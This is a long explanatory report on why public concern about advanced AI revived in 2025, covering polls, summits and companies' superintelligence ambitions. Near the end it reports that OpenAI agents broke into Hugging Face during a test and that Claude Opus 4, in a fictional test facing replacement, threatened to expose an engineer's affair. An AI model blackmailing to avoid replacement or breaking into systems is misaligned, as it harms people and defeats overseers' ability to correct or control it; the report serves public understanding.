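# What revived public concern about advanced AI in 2025

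## Public worry about AI before 2025

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) covers the fears of people outside the field, from losing a job to human extinction. It became mainstream again in 2025. Forecasters published scenarios in which AI escapes human control within a few years, and a book on extinction by AI became a bestseller. Several AI companies named superintelligence as their goal, while campaigners called for a ban on it. Parents also linked chatbots to their teenage children's suicides, young graduates feared for their first jobs, and residents of American towns fought the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

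It is far from clear that all of this is one phenomenon, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who resents a higher electricity bill can both tick "concerned about AI" on a survey.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Everyday harms are present or near-term harms to ordinary life, such as lost jobs, harmed children, higher power bills and fake media. The difference is one of scale and has little to do with whether the AI misbehaves. If a chatbot obediently gives a terrorist the recipe for a pathogen, that is a catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself does an everyday harm, however terrible it is for his family. Some fears are hard to classify. A few thousand lost jobs are an everyday harm, but an economy that no longer needs human workers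 might leave people with little control over anything.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and most arguments about extinction concern it. The usual reasoning is that a system better than people at planning, persuasion and research could resist attempts to correct it or switch it off, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intended, so humanity might not survive the first serious mistake. Fears about jobs don't depend on superintelligence, because AGI would be enough to justify them, and for some jobs so would the chatbots already on sale.

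AI researchers disagree among themselves about the danger. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them answered a question on the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares recount in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. (Nate Soares is himself a party to the argument. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the bestseller on extinction.)

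Three further terms distinguish things that the word "concern" tends to blur. Attitude is what people say about AI when a survey asks them. Salience is how high AI ranks among all the issues they care about. Attention is how much they search for, read and share about AI, whatever they think of it. For example, a voter might tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, but never look the subject up and vote on rents and grocery prices. Her attention to AI and its salience for her are both low, so a politician who reads only the poll will misjudge how much the issue matters to her.

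Before 2025, researchers studying public opinion on AI mostly measured what people knew and believed. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, using a database of 189 public opinion studies. In those studies, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotions. Dreksler and colleagues caution that whether people say they support AI is weak evidence of how they will act, politically or in daily life.

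### Old worries

Public unease about thinking machines is older than the current technology. In April 2015, 72% of Americans polled by Monmouth University said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In January 2023, after AI had gone from a laboratory subject to a consumer product, 73% said so. Dreksler and colleagues include both polls in their review.

People also reported fear of extinction when pollsters asked about it. In a 2023 survey of about a thousand registered US voters by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, half were very or extremely concerned that AI would cause humans to go extinct. More of them worried about hackers using AI to steal their personal data (81%) or somebody using it to create a bioweapon (75%), and extinction had the lowest figure of the seven dangers that Dreksler and colleagues list from the survey.

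Concern about AI looked even smaller when pollsters also asked about other kinds of danger. Early in 2023 the polling firm Public First asked people in the United States and Britain about the next fifty years, and in both countries they were more concerned about nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and a pandemic than about AI. Some 28% of Americans and 20% of Britons saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation, the lowest share for any danger on the list. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that polls on AI alone may make it seem to matter more to people than it does, though they add that the evidence is thin and was already out of date when they wrote.

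### The wave of 2023 and the quieter year after it

The company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Large numbers of people began knowingly using AI, which they had used for years in spam filters and social media feeds, mostly without realising it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. The signatories raised everyday harms alongside catastrophic risk, asking in the same passage whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether companies should automate away all the jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. More than 31,000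 people eventually signed the letter, but no pause followed.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much narrower statement. In its single sentence, the signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no policy proposal and no mention of jobs or propaganda. The organisers deliberately kept it short. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion.

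The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, alongside the heads of three frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The warning made news because executives rarely say that their own industry might cause human extinction. It also drew a complaint, reported by TechTarget at the time, that society would do better to address the bias already present in AI systems. The dispute over whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms began in earnest with this statement.

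Much of the public seemed to agree with the signatories. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the sentence for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with it, according to Kestin and Soares. A year later, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed did. Agreeing requires nothing of the respondent, and few people object to calling extinction a priority, so the 70% is good evidence of an attitude but poor evidence of anything stronger. General unease was also growing. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022.

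Governments took up the subject in the autumn, seven months after activists had asked for a pause. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. Days later, officials from many countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models.

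Advanced AI drew somewhat less public attention in 2024, though official work continued. A second summit met in Seoul in May, the European Union's AI Act took effect in August, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. But these were matters for specialists, and nothing that year reached as many people as the two texts of 2023. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an open letter on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. By the institute's own count, it gathered 2,672 signatures, less than a tenth of the number on the pause letter. This is only a rough gauge of public attention, since the letters covered different subjects and the institute may not have promoted them equally hard. It also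 doesn't show whether people had become less worried.

### January and February 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 items at once, and the AI order is the 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and another on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI, which suggests that AI was then a minor subject in American politics.

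The revoked order required developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, and required federal agencies to study the risks of AI. It also included protections for workers and consumers, so it addressed both catastrophic risk and everyday harms. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, by the business research group The Conference Board, explained that Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition because it worried that the order stifled innovation.

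Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and used the word "safe" only once, in the title of Biden's revoked order. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

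The change of mood went beyond Washington. On 10 and 11 February 2025, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the successor to the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but its name no longer included "safety", and much of the attention shifted to investment. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced that a European initiative had reached €200 billion. She defended the AI Act and also promised to cut red tape.

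Vice President JD Vance put the American position bluntly. In a speech that The Journal reported, he told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. They also caught Altman telling Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", less than two years after he had put his name to the sentence on extinction. (The two positions are compatible, since that sentence called for no specific regulation, but the change of emphasis is hard to miss.)

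The summit ended with a declaration in which the signatories promised to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", so that safety was now only one of seven goals. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, and the United States and Britain refused for very different reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, pointed out that the hosts had persuaded China to sign. Only a few people in Paris still warned about AI as people had in 2023. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, said that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

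### Why 2025 looks like a resurgence

Officials had moved away from safety faster than the public had. The polls that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed showed general support for careful management and regulation of AI, and only low to moderate trust in technology companies to regulate themselves. Compared with that winter, the rest of 2025 looks like a resurgence, at least of the argument about extinction. It came back with new forecasts, a book and, in October, a call for prohibition, whereas the signatories of 2023 had asked for a six-month pause.

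The word "revived" fits worries about power bills and teenagers' mental health less well. These became two of the most heated AI subjects of 2025, but few people had picked out related risks two years earlier. When Public First asked people in 2023 which of seven possible risks from advanced AI were most important, 44% of Americans and 49% of Britons picked unemployment. Only 15% and 16% picked a large rise in electricity consumption, the lowest share in each country. In a British government survey later that year, respondents could choose up to three of nine risks, and 14% chose the effects of AI on mental health, which tied for last place.

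Dreksler and colleagues published their review on 22 January 2025, the day before Trump signed his order on AI dominance. They predicted that concern would increase in the coming years because people would hear more about AI, see politicians argue over it, and feel its effects in their own lives and work. None of those causes requires anybody to accept that AI could end humanity. A resurgence in 2025, if there was one, could mean that more people came to worry about AI, that the same people moved it up their list of worries, or only that everyone heard more about it.

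## What surveys show about concern in 2025

Four pollsters have each asked Americans their own general question about AI more than once since 2021. Three found people more negative in the first half of 2026 than about a year earlier. The fourth, whose record goes back furthest, found that worry jumped in 2023 and has hardly changed since. These findings can both be right because the pollsters ask about different things.

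### The four series

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who felt more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and then stopped rising. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported 50% for June 2025, and Pew Research Center (2026) reported 52% for June 2026. So nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

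YouGov asks people to predict the effects of AI on society, on a scale from very positive to very negative. The share who chose one of the two negative answers rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% at the end of June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It was 45% in August (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and 49% in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026).

Gallup and Bentley University ask every May whether AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 40% of the 5,458 adults interviewed said it does more harm (Bentley University and Gallup, 2023). That share fell to 31% in 2024 (Gallup, 2024) and was the same in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that it had since risen to 39%. Whether these surveys show Americans turning against AI depends on the starting year, since the latest figure is 8 points higher than in 2025 but 1 point lower than in 2023.

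In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share rose to 55% in the 2026 survey of the same name, though Quinnipiac has only these two readings.

| Pollster | What people judge | Middle answer on offer | Negative share | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel | Equally concerned and excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | 5,023 adults in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, from a panel with random recruitment |
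| YouGov | What the effects of AI on society will be | Neither positive nor negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August), 49% (January 2026) | 1,112 to 1,133 adult citizens in the last three polls, from an opt-in online panel |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good | Equal amounts of harm and good | 40% (May 2023), 31% (May 2024), 31% (May 2025), 39% (May 2026) | 3,007 adults in 2025 and 3,270 in 2026, from a panel with random recruitment |
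| Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day life | None | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 1,562 adults, then 1,397, by phone at random numbers |

### How big a change has to be

The share of negative responses in YouGov's polls fell two points between June and August 2025, then rose four points by January 2026. Chance alone could produce both changes, so they are not good evidence that opinion improved over the summer and worsened in the autumn.

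Each of these polls covers about 1,100 people and has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This means that if YouGov ran the same poll again and again on fresh samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 4 points of the true figure. (This assumes that only luck makes one sample differ from another.) A comparison of two polls involves two such errors. They are independent and often partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is smaller than 8 points. It is the square root of the sum of the squares:

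√(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 34% to 47% is more than twice the margin of error for a change between two polls, so it is very unlikely to be sampling error. The rise from 45% to 49% is too small to distinguish from no change. The changes from December to March and from April to June are six points each and barely exceed the margin, which is a reason not to rely much on any single pair of polls. YouGov gives no margins of error for its polls before June 2025, but they are probably similar.

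One change after the summer was larger than the margin of error. The share of Americans who expected "very negative" effects rose from 20% in August to 27% in January. The margin is smaller for answers that fewer people give, and here it was about 4.7 points. Americans may not have become more likely to hold a negative view in those months, but more of them held one strongly.

Pew found little change in concern. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. By the same arithmetic, a change between two polls of that precision must be about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so a rise close to the size of YouGov's would have been obvious. The two-point increase by June 2026 is below that threshold.

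Quinnipiac's 11-point jump is also larger than sampling error would explain, though the two published margins of error are not comparable. The 3.3-point margin for 2026 includes the extra uncertainty from weighting the sample to match the population. The 2.5-point margin for 2025 apparently doesn't, since the textbook formula gives 2.5 for an unweighted sample of 1,562 people. If weighting added a similar amount of uncertainty in 2025, that year's margin was really about 3.1 points, and the polls had to differ by about 4.5 points for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Gallup's eight-point rise is also well beyond what chance would produce in samples of more than 3,000.

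### Why the pollsters get different answers

These margins don't cover the effect of question wording, which can matter more than anything that happened in 2025. For example, in Gallup's May 2025 poll, 31% said that AI does more harm than good. In another Gallup survey that summer, 49% said that AI "threatens to harm humans and society", according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). The second survey made people choose between that statement and one describing AI as just the latest in a long line of useful technologies, so people who would have said "equal amounts of harm and good" had to pick a side.

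Two Ipsos polls taken weeks apart in the autumn of 2026 showed an even wider gap. In the later poll, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the earlier one, for Reuters, 39% said AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. News in the weeks between may have changed some people's minds, but hardly enough to quadruple the number who approve of AI. Most of the difference must come from how easily people could avoid the question in each poll.

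These surveys measure concern differently. When Quinnipiac University asked people in March 2026 how concerned they were about AI, 80% said very or somewhat concerned. Three months later, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Someone who is equally concerned and excited counts as concerned in the first poll but not in the second.

Differences in wording explain the polls' different levels of concern better than their different trends, because each pollster kept its own question the same. But Quinnipiac changed the questions that came before it. In 2026 it asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI before asking about harm. In 2025 it had asked about their knowledge of AI, then their trust in it and use of it. A respondent who has just said she is very concerned may find it awkward to predict more good than harm, so some of the 11-point change could come from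 the new question order.

How pollsters find respondents also matters. Pew starts from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of being invited. YouGov selects from people who signed up to take surveys, then weights the results so that the sample resembles the country in age, race, education, past vote and a few other traits. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, if the volunteers spend more time online than other people of the same age and education, they may also use AI more, and users are more optimistic about it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have positive effects on society, while 27% expected negative ones. Since 47% of all respondents expected negative effects, roughly 56% of everyone else must have expected them.

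Pew recruits at random, but only about 3% of the people it originally tried to recruit ended up in the 2025 survey, because the rest refused to join the panel or later dropped out. An opt-in panel like YouGov's is more likely to get the level of concern wrong than the trend, since largely the same kinds of people volunteer each time. The rise YouGov found is therefore better evidence than its 47% figure.

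Timing explains only some of the differences between the surveys. Gallup (2025) interviewed people on 5–12 May and Gallup (2026) on 4–11 May a year later, so the eight-point rise could have happened at any time in between, which is consistent with the results from YouGov and Quinnipiac. But Pew and YouGov both interviewed people in June 2025, and by then YouGov had recorded a rise of 13 points in half a year, while Pew had recorded none since 2024.

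An unusual reading in December 2024 would explain only part of this, because the negative share still rose by nine points between March 2025 and the following January. The difference between the questions is a more likely cause. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or excited, while YouGov asks what effects they expect. A teacher who felt uneasy after trying ChatGPT in 2023 could have told Pew then that she was more concerned than excited, and told YouGov that she expected the effects on society to be neither positive nor negative. If she came to expect bad effects two years later, after marking a few hundred essays written by a chatbot, her answer to YouGov would change but her answer to Pew would not. This explanation is a guess, since the pollsters interviewed different people and nobody can check how the same person would have answered both.

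Some of the rise in concern seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. Between the two polls compared in Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, but the share who expected more good fell by only four, from 38% to 34%. The share who gave no opinion fell by the other seven points, from 18% to 11%. Among those who did answer, the share expecting harm rose less, from 54% to 62%. Another Quinnipiac question, on whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, shows the same pattern. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, the share who said yes stayed at 5%, and fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge.

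Pew's data show a weaker version of this. The share of Americans who wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in June 2025, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%. These are separate samples, so we can't track how individuals changed their answers, but the simplest reading is that many undecided people made up their minds about AI in 2025, mostly against it.

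### Hearing more about AI

Dreksler and colleagues had predicted that concern would increase partly because people would hear more about AI. The share of adults who told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about it did rise, by seven points every year, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. But between 2023 and 2025, as that share went from 33% to 47%, the share who were more concerned than excited slipped from 52% to 50%. Hearing more about AI is evidently not enough to make people feel worse about it, at least on balance.

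The four series also don't measure how important people think AI is compared with other issues. The usual measure is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Any single technology is unlikely to be named often, because Gallup offers no list of answers and AI has to compete with inflation, immigration and the government.

Kennedy and colleagues come closest to measuring political priorities with a question about the attention AI gets. Some 36% of adults thought that others had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and 21% thought they had made it a bigger deal. Many people therefore consider AI important, but they may not be willing to give up anything else they want from a politician for it, and some may think it important because they expect it to cure diseases. The increases in concern in 2025 are changes in attitude and don't establish a shift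 in political priorities.

### Other countries

The pattern of a jump in 2023 and a plateau after it is not peculiar to the United States. Ipsos has asked people in a changing list of countries since 2022 whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by a Stanford University institute, shows the share who agreed at 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The changes in the list of countries may have moved these averages a little, but the resemblance to Pew's series is striking. (The 2025 round, with 23,216 adults in 30 countries, ended on 4 April, too early to register most of that year's events.)

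People in these countries became more hopeful about AI at the same time. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos asks about nervousness and benefits separately, so respondents can agree with both statements, and evidently many do. Pew asks respondents to weigh positive feelings against negative ones. Some of the largest gains were in Europe, including 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, although people there remained less positive than people in much of Asia and Latin America.

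North Americans and Europeans tend to be more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. Nervousness rose fastest in India, by 14 points in a single year. Americans' nervousness may be partly because they distrust their government to regulate AI. Only 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison, against an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. But trust in government differs between countries for many reasons unrelated to AI, and these figures cannot show that trust makes people calmer about it.

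### Which concern rose, and when

Of the four series, only YouGov's has several readings inside 2025, so dating the rise within the year depends on it. The clear increase in the negative share had all happened by the end of June. The book on extinction came out in September and the call to prohibit superintelligence in October, so neither can have caused that increase. At most, they contributed to the later shift toward the "very negative" end of the scale. Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures are consistent with a further rise in late 2025 or early 2026, but they are not enough to establish one.

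General survey questions give only a rough idea of what people were worried about. Quinnipiac and Pew ask about day-to-day life, which points towards everyday harms. Gallup and YouGov leave people free to think of anything from bad customer service to extinction.

Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans in June 2025 rated the risks of AI to society as high, and asked this group for the main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human skills and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Some 17% worried about whether people can control AI, though they may not all have had a catastrophe in mind. One of them, a man in his sixties, complained that society would be too slow to regulate the technology, which a person can think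 without expecting a machine to take over. Even if every answer in this category referred to a catastrophe, it would come to about one adult in ten, and most people who rated the risks as high would still have given a different main reason.

That poll shows what people feared at one moment, not which fears had grown. YouGov asked about specific worries in both March and June 2025, and nearly all of them rose. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points, and worry about extinction rose by six. These increases are too similar to show that one fear grew more than another. Since the same respondents answered all these questions, the increases seem to reflect a more negative view of AI in general rather than five separate changes. The exception was workers' concern about their own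 jobs. In June 2025, 35% of American workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, the same share as in July 2023.

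## AI companies openly seeking superintelligence

In early 2025, while YouGov was finding Americans more negative about AI, OpenAI began to call superintelligence its goal. Until then, mostly specialists had used the word. By November, Meta and Microsoft had both put it in the names of new teams. The companies rarely defined the word precisely, and when they did, their definitions differed.

### OpenAI raises its target

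On 5 January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections* (2025), a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its aim beyond that, to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He didn't explain what he meant by the true sense. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and superintelligence meant systems smarter still, so the two differed only in degree.

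Altman had already started to play down AGI, and superintelligence had become the name for the AI expected to change everything. TIME quoted his December 2024 guess that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", and that superintelligence was still a long way beyond it. In *Three Observations*, a February post, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that works at human level in many fields, which is a lower bar than "smarter than humans".

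Rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI spread on X, and some of Sam Altman's followers believed them. On 20 January, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman was trying to calm them.

The next day he appeared beside President Trump to promote a plan to build data centers. OpenAI said in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) that a new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The initial funding came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. Goldman (2025) called the project arguably the tech industry's biggest gamble ever. OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, and its announcement mentioned AGI but not superintelligence.

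Altman gave his reasons for spending so much in *Three Observations*. He claimed that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

If so, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. If each step costs ten times as much as the last, a company that spent $1 billion on today's model would need $10 billion for the next step and $100 billion for the one after. Altman also claimed that the value to society of equal steps grows faster than exponentially, so the gains would eventually exceed the costs. He added that the price of using AI of any given ability falls about tenfold a year. Researchers have measured how models improve with more resources, but the argument for ever-larger investment also depends on the claim about value, which is much more speculative because nobody can measure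 what systems that don't exist yet would be worth.

Altman made his boldest statement on 10 June, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms human life. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the term in 2005, expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and to merge with people around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a gentler version, in which people would get used to each new wonder and soon expect a bigger one, while AI sped up the research that produces better AI. He expected systems capable of new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, but he still didn't define superintelligence.

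By September he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Meta's personal version

Meta adopted the word "superintelligence" when it was struggling to keep up with its rivals. According to Fortune (2025), its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and it had yet to release a model that could "reason" as its rivals' did. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would build it for everyone. He didn't define the term, so reporters supplied their own definitions. Fortune's was close to the usual one. The definition in Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) was less demanding: systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than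 humans", which would include AGI.

Zuckerberg's memo also introduced eleven researchers, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. Two weeks earlier, Altman had complained on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but said none of his best people had accepted (Bloomberg, *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*, 2025).

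The size of these offers is disputed. Andrew Bosworth, a Meta executive, told employees that $100 million was the total compensation offered to some hires, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, while the median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year, apparently before stock and bonuses. Ma (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* that one offer had reportedly passed $1 billion by August. Altman told CNBC that companies were betting on a few remaining ideas that a "medium-sized handful of people" could discover. He thought many thousands of people could do this work, though as an employer losing staff he had an interest in saying so.

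In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter dated 30 July, Zuckerberg described a future in which everyone has an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals, create things and be better friends, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. Much of this would require only a very good assistant, not a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

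He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Zuckerberg also acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced, or released for anyone to download and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might become less open.

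### Microsoft's humanist version

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published on 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He also announced a team to build something more modest, which he called "humanist superintelligence". It would consist of systems designed for particular problems, with limits on their autonomy so that people stay in control.

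His main example was medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of a set of famously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. But a system that only diagnoses illness, like one that only plays chess, would not be superintelligent in the usual sense.

Microsoft had previously agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). It announced its superintelligence team after the two companies reached a new deal. Suleyman presented his approach as a rejection of the race. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," he told Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. "That would just be a crazy suicide mission."

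### The case for building it

All three men argue from the history of technology. Suleyman credits human intelligence and invention with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 over the past 250 years, and thinks such progress will continue through AI. Zuckerberg points out that 90% of people were farmers two centuries ago, and that technology freed most of their descendants to do other things. Altman imagines a decade of research done in a year or even a month. In his September post, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth, and that too little capacity would force a choice between the two.

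Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but thinks that society would become rich enough, quickly enough, to consider policies it could never afford before. He argues in *Reflections* that companies should release AI gradually, so that people can adapt and developers can learn from mistakes. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposes first solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

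Suleyman thinks humanist systems could provide almost all of these benefits while avoiding the most extreme risks. If he is right, there is little reason to build unrestricted superintelligence. But he also concedes that less safe versions might develop faster, so a careful company could lose to a careless one unless companies and governments coordinate. Even executives who worry about the risks therefore have a reason to keep going.

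### The charge of marketing

VentureBeat called OpenAI's statements in January "massive hype". Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, described *The Gentle Singularity* as a familiar mixture of promoting AGI and playing down the disruption its arrival would cause. Grand goals help companies attract investors and scarce researchers. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Meta's investors cared about superintelligence mainly as a means to better products, which would keep people engaged and sell more advertising.

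Still, the spending is hard to explain as publicity. Meta expected to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centers in 2025, up from $28 billion in capital spending in 2023, and it put $14.3 billion into the startup Scale AI as part of the deal to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. This is good evidence that Meta wanted much more capable AI, but weaker evidence that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence, since better AI could also pay for itself by helping Meta sell advertising.

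Other critics complain that the companies make superintelligence sound too safe. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. In the newsletter Faster, Please!, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025) treats the essay as a serious forecast that is also meant to persuade, starting with its reassuring title. These criticisms are compatible, since a company can exaggerate how soon superintelligence will arrive while understating how dangerous it would be.

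Altman was still enthusiastic in July 2026, when he told an interviewer that superintelligent AI would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to Fortune. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Blackmail in the laboratory

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, along with a 120-page *System Card* (2025) describing how it had tested the model. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read internal emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its response and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most of the test scenarios it threatened to expose the affair, Fortune (2025) reported.

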